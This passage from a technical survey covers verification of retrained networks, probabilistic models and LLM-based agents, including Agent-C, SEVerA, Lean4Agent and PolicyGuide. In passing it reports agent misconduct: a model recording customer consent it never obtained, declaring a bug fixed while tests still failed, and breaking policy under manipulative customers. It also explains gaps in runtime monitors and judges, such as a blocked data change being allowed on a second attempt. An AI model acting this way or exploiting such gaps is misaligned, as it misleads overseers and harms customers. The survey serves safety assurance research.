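Here E is the average over the task's data and δ is the highest acceptable average penalty. The new weights can come from any training method and any data, and the guarantee holds as long as they stay in T. A region that contains only the current weights meets the definition but allows no change, so the aim is to find the largest such region.

For example, a one-neuron model f(x) = wx + b might be required to keep its output at or below 1 for every x between 0 and 1. The box with w from 0.3 to 0.7 and b from 0 to 0.3 is safe, because the largest possible output is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 = 1. If retraining gives w = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the output could reach 1.1. The tool projects the update onto the box by moving each number to the nearest permitted value, so w becomes 0.7 and b stays at 0.2, and no new proof is needed because the whole box is already known to be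 safe.

The box also blocks harmless updates. With w = 0.9 and b = 0.05 the output never exceeds 0.95, but the tool still lowers w to 0.7. A box with w up to 0.9 and b up to 0.1 would allow this update but rule out others, such as w = 0.7 and b = 0.3. The best box therefore depends on what the model will have to learn next.

For a real network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues push intervals through the layers as before, except that the input is now a fixed example and the weights vary. They look for a large box by optimising:

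L(α, λ) = size of the box + λ(δ − bound on the average penalty)

Here α holds the lower and upper limits of every weight. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the box to increase L and adjusting λ, which increases the penalty for violations while the bound is above δ. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses a smooth substitute for it. The tool then certifies the finished box using the real accuracy.

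When there are several tasks, the tool computes a box for each and keeps the weights inside the intersection of the boxes. If a second task in the small example needs w between 0.5 and 1, the remaining range is 0.5 to 0.7. The intersection can only shrink as tasks are added, and learning has to stop if it becomes empty. If the developers have kept some of the old data, they can compute a new box around the current weights instead.

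The one-neuron example covers every input between 0 and 1, but the guarantee in the paper covers only an average over data. A refund classifier with 95% guaranteed accuracy could be wrong about every customer in a small group. The tool estimates the average from a sample, so it has to leave a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for accuracy measured on N examples, where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The examples must be independent draws from the task's data, and strictly they must not have influenced the choice of box.

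In the main experiments, small networks learned to recognise ten digits in five tasks of two digits each. Their accuracy was broadly competitive with that of standard methods for reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

The search enlarged the boxes by widening the limits of weights that hardly mattered and left almost no room for the important ones to change, so the largest boxes were not the most useful. In one test, accuracy on the second task was 20%. It rose to 73% when the researchers used a little data from that task to choose which weights could change and froze the other 82.5%. Without such data, the best result was 39%.

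Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tested larger models, but updated only a small part of each. For photographs, they trained the final part of an image network. For detecting hate speech and classifying sentiment in several languages, they trained a single layer on top of text representations from fixed language models. The guarantee therefore covers a small classifier, not changes to the language model. Interval bounds become looser with every layer, which can leave the early layers of deep networks with almost no freedom to change.

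### Retraining a policy that acts repeatedly

An average is a weak guarantee for an agent that makes many decisions in a row, because one bad choice can ruin a run. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) adapts the same technique to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It replaces the average with a condition that must hold in every state where a mistake is possible.

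An engineer first labels an action as unsafe in a given state if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. On a grid of ice with holes, for example, stepping towards an adjacent hole is unsafe. The tool then searches for a box of weights (an interval for each weight) in which the policy ranks a safe action highest in every state that has an unsafe one. By induction, an agent with weights in this box that starts in a safe state never reaches an unsafe one. The proof uses only the labels, so the tool does not need a full model of the environment.

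To search for the box, the tool needs a smooth condition that guarantees a safe choice. If M actions are safe in some state and the policy gives them a combined probability above M/(M + 1), the most likely safe action has a probability above 1/(M + 1) and every unsafe action has a lower one. With two safe actions, a combined probability above two-thirds is enough. Some policies that fail this test would still choose safely, so the box may be smaller than necessary.

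Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one frozen lake and then on another with the holes in different places. They compared their method with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. The results are averages over ten training runs:

| Retraining method | Safe choices in risky states, old lake | Safe runs, old lake | Reward, old lake | Reward, new lake |
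|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The unrestricted policy chose safely in 88% of the risky states, but only 10% of its runs were safe. It would still have met a guarantee of 88% average accuracy. In a second game, where agents collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, unrestricted policies chose badly in 7% of the old task's risky states, but all their runs were safe because they never reached those states. SafeAdapt's condition is stricter than those runs required, but it holds wherever the agent starts.

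These environments are tiny, and the lakes are grids of at most eight by eight squares. The method needs a finite list of states, at least one safe action in each state, and an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action. The box may contain no policy that performs the new task well, and on the largest lake SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task than the other methods. The certificate covers only the old lake, so an agent that stays inside the box can still fall into a hole on the new one.

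## What happens to a guarantee when the environment changes?

An agent can stop meeting its specification even when its decision policy stays the same, because every proof about a policy assumes a model of the environment, and the environment can change. In the frozen lake example, the holes moved all at once, but many changes are gradual, such as an outside service that fails a little more often each month. Engineers add probabilities to the model to work out when such a change breaks a guarantee.

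### Models with probabilities

A Markov chain is a state-transition model in which every transition has a probability, and the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. The next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the refund agent looks up each parcel in a courier's tracking service and may try three times. The shop accepts a failed lookup in at most 1% of cases. The chain has a state for each attempt, plus "found" and "failed". An attempt leads to "found" with probability p. Otherwise it leads to the next attempt or, after the third, to "failed". In probabilistic temporal logic, the requirement is:

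P≤0.01 [◇ failed]

A lookup fails only if all three attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)³. With p = 0.8 this is 0.8%, so the agent meets the requirement. If the courier's service deteriorates and p falls to 0.7, the probability rises to 2.7% and the same agent violates the requirement. The agent meets the requirement only when p is at least about 0.785.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. For example, after a failed attempt the agent might retry or ask a different tracking service. A decision policy specifies how the agent chooses, which turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. A probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability of failure under one policy, or the highest probability of failure under any policy that the rules allow. In *Probabilistic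 Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) survey 25 years of such work, including an analysis of Bluetooth with models of more than 10 billion states. They also developed PRISM, one of the main tools.

### What 80 successes in 100 trials can prove

The value of p usually comes from a log. If 80 of the last 100 attempts succeeded, the obvious estimate is 0.8, which passes. But a service with a true rate of 0.75 could easily produce the same log. The Clopper–Pearson method calculates a range that contains the true rate in at least 95% of such samples. Here that range is 70.8% to 87.3%, so the probability of a failed lookup could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.5%, and the log isn't enough to show whether the agent meets the guarantee. If 80% of attempts kept succeeding, the shop would need a log of roughly 2,800 attempts before the lower end of the range passed. It could instead allow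 a fourth attempt, which would reduce the failure probability to 0.7% even at the lower end of the current range.

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the model checker assumes the values in those ranges that are worst for the agent. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) distinguishes static uncertainty, where the probabilities stay fixed throughout a run, from uncertainty where they can change during it. A proof that allows for changing probabilities still holds when a service's behavior drifts, as long as the probabilities stay within their ranges.

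In a larger model, the ranges quickly become wide. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard method, which divides the accepted 5% chance of error among all the transitions, so each range must be wider for the same amount of data. Later attempts also have less data. Of 100 lookups, about 20 reach a second attempt and about four reach a third. If three of those four succeed, the 95% range for the success rate is 19% to 99%.

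If the engineer knows that all three attempts have the same success rate, the tool can pool their data. Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to rates that are related but not equal. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable channels, and its position determines how much each channel contributes to the chance of success. If the assumed relation is right, observations from one position also substantially narrow the ranges for positions the rover has never visited.

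### Checking again while the system runs

Self-adaptive software repeats verification after deployment. It usually runs a loop that monitors the system and its surroundings, updates the model, checks candidate configurations against the requirements, and switches to one that passes. If p falls to 0.7, the loop could switch the refund agent to four attempts, and the chance that all four fail is 0.81%.

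*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a loop of this kind built around PRISM. One of its test systems is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors, which must take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres and use at most 120 joules on them. The vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slows from four measurements per second to one. If the vehicle kept the same speed and sensors, it would take only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller checks 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, discards those that break either limit, and picks the remaining one that minimises its objective function. The vehicle then uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.

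These checks took less than 1.5 seconds in total. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle stops. Checking time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, so Calinescu and colleagues consider the tool suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

Candidates can also come from a language model. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated robot that must visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips sideways. The language model writes a decision policy as an ordered list of rules, such as moving closer to the goal unless the robot might slip into the obstacle's path. Before each run on a new map, PRISM checks the current list. If it fails, the software tries the other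 stored lists. If none passes, it requests a new list, which must also pass. On one map, the best stored list had a 79.3% chance of meeting the task requirement, below the 80% threshold, so the software rejected it and obtained a new list with an 82.2% chance.

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, whereas writing a new one took 808. On maps held back for testing, about 90% of checks succeeded, and checking was 15 to 103 times as fast as computing a new strategy for the map with PRISM. No list passed in long games of Pac-Man, where the required result was close to the best possible. The guarantee still depends on the model of each new environment, which Arya and colleagues assume is exact.

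### Reusing earlier calculations

When only the probabilities change, a parametric model checker can do most of the computation in advance. It leaves the probabilities as unknowns and produces a formula. For the lookup, that formula is (1 − p)³, and the running system only has to insert the latest p.

Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, use a fruit-picking robot as an example. It positions itself successfully with probability a and then fails to pick the fruit with probability b. After a failed pick it starts again with probability c, or else gives up. If x is its overall chance of success, then x = a(1 − b) + abcx, which gives:

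x = a(1 − b) / (1 − abc)

With a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the robot succeeds 73% of the time. If the fruit gets harder to pick and b rises to 0.5, the same formula gives 58% without another run of the model checker.

The formula no longer applies once the structure changes, for example when an administrator adds a server. *An Incremental Verification Framework for Component-Based Software Systems* (Johnson, Calinescu and Kikuchi, 2013) handles such changes with a tool called INVEST. It verifies each component separately and records a guaranteed probability that the component will not fail. A larger component's guarantee depends on the guarantees of the smaller ones inside it. After a change, INVEST rechecks the changed component, then the component that contains it, and so on up to the whole system. It stops early if a component's new guarantee is at least as good as its old one, because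 the guarantees above it relied only on the old figure.

One example of INVEST's use is a web service spread over four servers. When one server fails, the guarantee for the web and application software drops from 99.999% to 99.49%. INVEST therefore continues up to the whole service and lowers its guarantee from 99.75% to 99.24%. When the administrator adds a third database, the guarantee for the databases rises from 99.75% to 99.99%. INVEST stops there, which leaves the recorded guarantee for the whole service lower than it could be, but still correct.

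Rechecking took less than half a second at every system size tested when a server lost a disk, and less than 60 milliseconds when a server became more reliable. The time needed to verify all the components again grew rapidly with system size. A follow-up by Johnson, Sinha and colleagues (2015), *A Multi-Agent Framework for Dependable Adaptation of Evolving System Architectures*, gives each component a software agent that detects changes, rechecks its own component and notifies the agents that depend on it.

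### Keeping the safety argument up to date

Regulators in fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and medical devices expect more than a verification result. They may also require an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If the system reconfigures itself, a fixed assurance case soon goes out of date.

ENTRUST therefore leaves gaps in the part of the argument written before deployment. Evidence that the controller cannot deadlock, and that the vehicle will stop if no configuration passes, is available from the start. Evidence about measurements and energy depends on how the sensors are working, so the controller fills those gaps with PRISM's results after each reconfiguration. It keeps every version of the argument, so an auditor can see why the vehicle was using sensors 1 and 2 at a given moment. Where a person must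 approve major changes, that person can also examine the new version.

The argument depends on the requirements being right and the vehicle carrying out the controller's commands. Calinescu and colleagues tested it only on simulated changes and had not yet submitted it to a regulator.

### Noticing a change too late

The loop can respond only after the data reveal a change, and a long record of good service delays this. A common way to update an estimate is Bayesian averaging. If the old estimate p₀ carries the weight of n₀ observations, and k of n new attempts succeed, the new estimate is:

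(n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose the refund agent has 1,000 observations at 80%, and the true rate drops to 70%. If new attempts succeed at that rate, the estimate falls below the limit of 0.785 after 183 of them. Until then the loop does not act, and 2.7% of lookups fail. If the shop caps the weight of old data at 100 observations, 19 new attempts are enough, but a short run of chance failures can then cause a needless switch.

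In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) use such a cap with ranges instead of single estimates. Their ranges can widen again when new data contradict them. In one test, they swapped the probabilities of two actions partway through learning, so that the best action became the wrong one. Their method was the only one tested that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left out the usual statistical ranges because those assume fixed probabilities and "lose all meaning" after a change. The range of 70.8% to 87.3% has the same weakness if the service changed halfway through the 100 trials.

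A change detector is a statistical test that runs continuously and raises an alarm when recent data no longer fit the old pattern. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows that one such method remains valid when each observation depends on the previous one, as in a Markov chain. Verification adds its own delay. For self-driving cars, *Report on Compositional Verification and Incremental Verification* (Prandini, Stursberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes starting with a coarse model that quickly gives a cautious answer, and refining it while time remains.

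### Behaviour missing from the model

The formula (1 − p)³ assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the tracking service is completely down 20% of the time and otherwise always answers. A log of single attempts would again show about 80 successes in 100. But three attempts in quick succession would fail together, so the agent would fail 20% of its lookups instead of 0.8%. The engineer can't detect this from single attempts, however many are logged, but can detect it by comparing first and second attempts, because second attempts would almost never succeed. The engineer can then add an outage state to the model.

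Ranges alone do not solve this problem, because most methods assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. Suppose the agent may retry without limit. If p is at least 0.001, it eventually finds the parcel with probability 1, but if p can be zero, it may retry forever. A range that includes zero therefore changes which states the agent can reach. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers this case and proves that verification then resembles a game against the environment, which requires a special kind of automaton for the specification.

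Even this method needs a complete list of states. If the service starts returning details of the wrong parcel, the model counts the answer as "found", and every check still passes.

### When the agent's actions change the data

An agent that switches away from a failing service stops collecting data about it, so it cannot notice when the service recovers. The underwater vehicle briefly turns its degraded sensors back on at regular intervals to check them. Suilen and colleagues have their agent sometimes take an action other than its preferred one. Both methods sacrifice some performance, and random exploration is unacceptable where a single wrong action does serious harm. Without such tests, the cautious choice is to assume, as Schnitzer and colleagues do, that the probabilities of an untried action's outcomes could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, but then an agent that plans for the worst case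 has little reason to try it.

The agent can also affect the service. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the average lookup takes 1.39 attempts instead of 1.24, so the agent sends 12% more requests to a service that is already struggling. This may push p down further. Moving to four attempts, as recommended earlier, adds to the load. A model with a fixed p cannot show this effect. Engineers can make p depend on the number of recent requests if they have data on how the service behaves under load. Otherwise they can model the service as an opponent in a stochastic game, an approach that Kwiatkowska and colleagues report for cloud systems. The opponent chooses the worst response the model allows, so the resulting guarantee may rule out harmless retries.

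## What can be proved about an agent built on a language model?

A tracking service either answers or fails, so engineers can describe it with a single probability. A language model can return any text, and it is far too large for the network verifiers described earlier. Nobody can currently prove that such a model will interpret every customer's message correctly.

The model is only one part of the agent, though. Ordinary code builds the prompt, reads the reply, calls the tools and decides what happens next, and engineers can analyse this code like any other program. *AgentVerify* (2026) treats the model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a state-transition model. Each kind of reply becomes a separate transition, so a proof covers every reply. If the refund agent's code sends every refund above €100 to a manager whatever the model replies, an engineer can prove that this rule always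 holds without knowing anything about the model.

The experiment in *AgentVerify* checked only recordings of finished runs, so it could not rule out violations in other runs. The method gave the right verdict in 13 of 15 synthetic scenarios, and the comparison method did so in 12.

Many other properties depend on what the model writes. The program can enforce such a property by checking each reply, or the engineer can assume that the model gets it right. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) grades the constraints on a model call by how strongly the program enforces them. Suppose the shop's agent must never refund more than €100. If only the prompt states this limit, the constraint is "prompt-only" and fails whenever the model makes a mistake or a customer's message leads it to ignore the limit. If code compares the amount with €100 before paying, the constraint is "code-checked" and fails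 only if the check has a bug. If the agent has no payment tool, the constraint is "capability-bound" and the model cannot break it.

### Enforcing a contract on each model call

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, enforce a contract on every model call in an agent. A planner, which is itself a language model, writes the agent as a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program may not call a model directly. Each call goes through a wrapper, which has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. The wrapper works as follows:

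1. A small prompting program turns the inputs into a prompt.
2. The model produces an output.
3. Code checks the output against the postcondition and returns it if it passes.
4. If it fails, the wrapper adds the failed conditions to the next prompt and tries again, up to five times in the experiments.
5. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a fallback, which is an ordinary program with no model in it. Dafny has already proved that the fallback meets the same contract.

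The result always satisfies the postcondition, because it has either passed the check or come from the fallback. Dafny uses these contracts to prove that the whole program meets its specification. If the proof fails, the planner receives the errors and writes another version.

One of the wrapped calls in the paper asks a small neural network for a number between l and u. The precondition is l ≤ u, the postcondition is l ≤ result ≤ u, and the fallback is:

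min(max(l, y), u)

Here y is the last rejected output. With l = 0.5 and u = 0.8, an output of 0.6 passes. If the network keeps returning 3, the fallback returns 0.8. The proof that the fallback stays within the bounds uses only l ≤ u and the definitions of min and max. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, so fine-tuning can't invalidate it.

The paper uses this call to recover a formula from noisy data. The true formula is √(1.23x) for positive x, and the user knows only that the answer must be at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for x above 1. The planner's program returns 0 if x is zero or less, and otherwise a·x^d, where one wrapped call supplies a between 1 and 1.5 and another supplies d between 0.5 and 0.8. For positive x up to 1, smaller exponents give larger results, so x^d is at least x^0.8. Above 1, larger exponents do, so x^d is at least √x. Since a is at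 least 1, multiplying by it cannot reduce the result, and the program meets the specification for every a and d that the calls can return. Training produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of about 1.109 and 0.5.

Dafny rejected another candidate, ax + b with a and b both between 0 and 1. If a and b were both 0, the result would fall below the required minimum.

SafeAdapt and similar methods also prove a retrained network safe in advance, but they have to keep each weight within a fixed range. SEVerA puts no limit on the weights because it checks the outputs instead. However, a program must be able to evaluate the contract on each output, so the contract can require that "the amount is at most €100" but not that "the customer is telling the truth".

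Banerjee and colleagues also assume without proof that several things are correct, including Dafny's translation of the finished program into Python, the contracts of library functions and a list of mathematical axioms. As printed, one axiom is that for every real x ≤ 1, x^d₁ ≤ x^d₂ whenever d₁ ≥ d₂. This is false for x = −1, d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, because (−1)² = 1 and (−1)¹ = −1. The example is unaffected because its program takes powers only of positive numbers. But if a proof used the axiom for negative numbers, the verifier could accept a program that violates its specification.

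### Rules about sequences of tool calls

Many rules for agents concern the sequence of tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks such rules before each call. In the paper's example, the agent may look up an order only if an earlier call found a user by email and that user owns the order.

Agent-C keeps a record of every call, its result and the relevant data from the shop's systems. When the model proposes a call, an SMT solver checks whether the record, with the new call added, can be continued in a way that satisfies all the rules. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. After a fixed number of attempts, it replaces the call with an error message that changes nothing. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complied with the rules before, it still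 complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. The proof concerns the checker, so it holds for any model. Agent-C also rejects the call if the solver runs out of time, which is safe but may stop useful work.

Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce, because Agent-C can block a forbidden call but cannot force the model to make a required one. Suppose an agent that opens a file must later close it. Agent-C allows the call that opens the file because the call that closes it could still follow. If the model ends the session without closing the file, Agent-C can only mark the session as ending in an error, and the guarantee for whole sessions excludes sessions that end in an error.

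The proof also depends on the record being accurate. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the shop's data. For actions that need the customer's consent, they add a tool that records the approval. If the model calls this tool without asking the customer, the record shows an approval that the customer never gave, and the rule counts as satisfied. Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account, but its formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", whether or not it is in the account.

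Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On the airline tasks, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy 70% of the time without Agent-C and always with it. The share of tasks it completed within the policy rose only from 42.0% to 43.5%. In 17 retail tests where the simulated customer wanted something forbidden, the model did it in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

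Other tools express sequence rules differently. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a temporal logic with time limits, which can require a minimum delay between two actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compiles rules into small automata, which check a call far faster than a language model could. *Sapien* (2026) describes allowed sequences with regular expressions and can pass conditions written in plain language to a language-model classifier. A proof about the sequence does not cover the classifier's mistakes.

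### How much work does the fallback do?

SEVerA uses Agent-C's checker as the contract for tool calls in customer-service tasks. Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four kinds of task, three of which are in the table. The fourth is recovering formulas from data.

| Benchmark | What the contract requires | Success with SEVerA | Success with comparison method | Fallback produced the final output |
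|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | Add only annotations to a program, so that Dafny can verify it | 97.0% | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | The same | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.9% |
| τ²-bench, retail | Every tool call obeys the shop's policy | 53.6% | 42.2% | 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | Every tool call obeys the airline's policy | 52.6% | 39.4% | 21.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics) | The answer is a well-formed expression | 66.0% | 44.7% | 2.1% |

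In the two τ²-bench rows, the comparison method is Agent-C with the same small model, Qwen3-8B. In formula recovery, SEVerA found a program that provably respected the known bounds in 33 of 35 problems. PySR, an established tool, broke the bounds on test data in 63% of problems.

SEVerA had no violations on any of the tasks, as its design should ensure if the checkers and the other trusted parts work. The success rates are more informative, but some come from small samples. Ten of the 50 airline tasks were used for training and two as examples, which left 38 for testing. SEVerA's success rate of 52.6% therefore represents 20 tasks, only five more than Agent-C completed. Banerjee and colleagues also report that SEVerA with the small model beat Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 52.6% to 47.3%. Kamath and colleagues report 43.5% for Sonnet, but on all 50 tasks of the older τ-bench, so the two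 results are not directly comparable.

The fallback is safe but rarely useful. In the Dafny tasks, it returns the program unchanged. Alone, it solved 5.4% of the airline tasks and none of the mathematics problems. More than a fifth of the airline results came from the fallback, but those results do not explain most of SEVerA's lead. When Banerjee and colleagues excluded cases that ended in the fallback, the lead fell from 13.2 to 9.7 percentage points on the airline tasks and from 10.1 to 8.1 on HumanEvalDafny. Without feedback telling the model which conditions it had failed, success on HumanEvalDafny fell to 88.8% and the fallback rate rose to 9.1%.

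In the mathematics task, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, still with no violations. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model only for this task. They had no access to the model's weights for the Dafny tasks, and they considered the training too expensive for customer service.

The proof remains valid after a model upgrade, even if the new model fails every check. In that case the agent would only run its fallbacks, so it would obey every rule but help almost nobody. A shop that replaces the model therefore has to measure the fallback and success rates again.

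### Assuming that each step works

No simple check can tell whether a model has found the true cause of a software bug. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, therefore assume that individual steps work and check whether the workflow makes sense under that assumption. They represent the workflow in Lean and check it in three layers:

- **Structure.** Lean checks that steps are reachable, that connections are valid, and that an earlier step produces every variable a later step reads. In one faulty workflow, four parallel searches save their results where the next step cannot read them.
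- **Meaning.** A language model reads each step's instruction and writes a precondition and a postcondition for it. Lean then checks that every precondition follows from what earlier steps are supposed to establish.
- **Finished runs.** After a run, Lean, Python programs and a language model acting as a judge compare the record with the postconditions, to find the step that failed.

The check of meaning assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. Wang and colleagues call this assumption LLMExec. It doesn't require the model to succeed every time, so a workflow can pass the check even if every step sometimes fails. Small failure rates add up over many steps, as in Dijkstra's calculation for components.

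Suppose the refund agent has one step that finds the customer's order and another that decides on the refund. The second step needs an order, and the first is supposed to supply one, so the workflow passes. If the model picks the wrong customer's order, LLMExec has failed in that run, and the proof does not cover what happens next.

The method finds real design faults. In one coding workflow, a step must verify a bug fix using evidence from an earlier step, but the designer chose a type of step that runs without the conversation history, so the evidence is missing. In a workflow for multiple-choice questions, the model is supposed to judge each answer independently but can see its verdicts on the earlier ones. Both workflows passed the ordinary format checker.

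The preconditions and postconditions come from a language model, so they can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues examined 1,460 of these annotations by hand and found 36 errors, mostly conditions that were too permissive. Correcting the errors did not change whether any workflow passed.

### Do verified workflows perform better?

Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they randomly chose three workflows that passed the semantic check and three that failed it. Five language models then ran these workflows on 50 hard programming problems from SWE-Bench-Verified and 100 questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench.

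| Benchmark | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
| Questions about papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

The average difference is 11.94 points. With only three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of it. A better test is to repair a failing workflow and run it again. Wang and colleagues gave the steps in the coding workflow with the missing evidence access to the conversation history. The share of problems solved rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. A similar repair to one workflow for reading papers raised its score from 22% to 43%. These results suggest that the faults themselves lowered the scores.

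A companion method, LeanEvolve, revises workflows that pass the check but fail on a particular problem. It uses the check of the finished run to locate the step that went wrong, and a language model rewrites that step. In one example, the agent declared a bug fixed while some tests were still failing. The revised instruction was to trace the whole chain of errors and run the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded.

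LeanEvolve raised the average score on the programming problems from 56.93% to 64.40%, a gain of 7.47 points. Part of this gain may come from trying again, because the workflow gets a second attempt at the same problem after the software has received the test results. The full method also includes free rewriting by a language model without the formal diagnosis. When Wang and colleagues removed that part, the gain fell to 5.07 points.

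Neither result shows that an agent is safe, because the benchmarks count solved problems and do not measure whether the agent did something forbidden while solving them. An agent could fix a bug and also delete a colleague's files without changing its score. SEVerA's results show that an agent can score well and still be unsafe. Without constraints, SEVerA's search produced an airline agent that completed 44.7% of tasks, compared with 39.4% for Agent-C, but broke the policy in 25.5% of conversations.

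### Letting a language model judge compliance

Some procedures include steps that a tool-call checker cannot detect. When a telecoms agent helps a customer with a faulty phone, it must diagnose the problem, tell the customer what to try, and check whether the fix worked. The customer performs some of these steps, and the agent may never make a call that changes data.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) handles such procedures with a second language model. Before deployment, software and a language model turn the written policy into a graph of required steps. After each customer message, the second model processes the conversation, judges which steps are complete, and gives the agent its next instruction. Ordinary code stores the current position in the graph.

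With GPT-5.4 as both agent and judge, the share of telecoms tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. The share rose from 46% to 62% for airline tasks, but only from 60% to 61% for retail tasks. Manipulative customers succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, down from 20%. Kang and colleagues also checked whether the telecoms agent had followed the procedure in the right order. It did so and completed the task in 56.2% of 160 runs, compared with 17.5% without guidance.

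Kang and colleagues prove that a judge can keep an agent within a procedure if the judge is always right, it is consulted before every action that could be the first departure from the procedure, and the agent cannot carry out any action the judge rejects. PolicyGuide does not guarantee any of these conditions. Its judge can make mistakes and normally runs only when the customer writes. If the agent tries to change data without authorisation, the software blocks the first attempt but allows an immediate second attempt. Kang and colleagues therefore call PolicyGuide "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee".

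Using a similar model as agent and judge is also a risk. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model that produces an unsafe plan may also justify it when asked to review it. Wang and colleagues found another reason for caution when they asked GPT-5.5 to score the six coding workflows. It gave scores of 2, 0 and 8 to the three that had passed Lean's check, and 4, 5 and 8 to the three that had failed.

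### What to check again after a change

The four approaches prove different things, so a change that is harmless under one can undo the guarantee of another.

| | SEVerA | Agent-C | Lean4Agent | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Every output meets the agent's specification | Every tool call it lets through keeps to the rules | Each step's precondition follows from what earlier steps should establish | Nothing about the running agent |
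| What it assumes | Correct axioms, library contracts, verifier and translation to Python | Correct rules, solver and records, and no outside changes to the data | LLMExec and correct annotations | The judge is usually right and the agent usually follows its advice |
| After a change to the prompt | The prompting program still has to finish and produce valid input | No new proof | The changed step's annotations, then the workflow | Tests of the agent's behaviour |
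| After a change to a tool | The tool's contract and every proof that uses it | The rules and data queries that mention the tool | The annotations of steps that use the tool, then the workflow | The graph, then the tests |
| After a change of model | No new proof, but the fallback and success rates | No new proof, but the success rate | Whether steps still achieve their postconditions in real runs | All tests, for a new agent or a new judge |
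| After a change to the workflow | The agent program | The rules, if the new workflow needs different ones | Structure, annotations and meaning | The graph, then the tests |

If the rules change, Agent-C can enforce the new ones immediately, but it does not show whether they still allow the old legitimate sequences. Checking this requires a comparison like the one Agenra makes for permissions.

Changes to tools need particular care because the agent's code and prompts may stay the same. Suppose the payment service starts adding the original shipping cost to every refund. The refund agent still checks that the amount it sends is at most €100, and the old proof still succeeds because it relies on the old contract for the payment service. But a customer with a €100 refund now receives more than €100 without a manager's approval.

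## What must be enforced while the system runs, and what does the enforcement trust?

Runtime verification checks a running system against a formal specification, using a monitor that checks events or actions as they happen. If someone has written a rule about the amount paid, a monitor can detect that the payment service has started adding shipping costs since deployment. A proof completed before deployment cannot detect that change.

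### Three verdicts

A monitor can observe only the events so far, so it needs a third verdict besides "satisfied" and "violated". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the usual definition. A formula is satisfied if every infinite continuation of those events makes it true, and violated if every continuation makes it false. Both verdicts are final, and until one is reached the verdict is "not yet known".

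Take the rule that a refund needs approval before payment, ¬pay W approve. A technique called formula progression rewrites the formula after each event into what the rest of the execution must satisfy. It uses the equation:

¬pay W approve = approve ∨ (¬pay ∧ ○(¬pay W approve))

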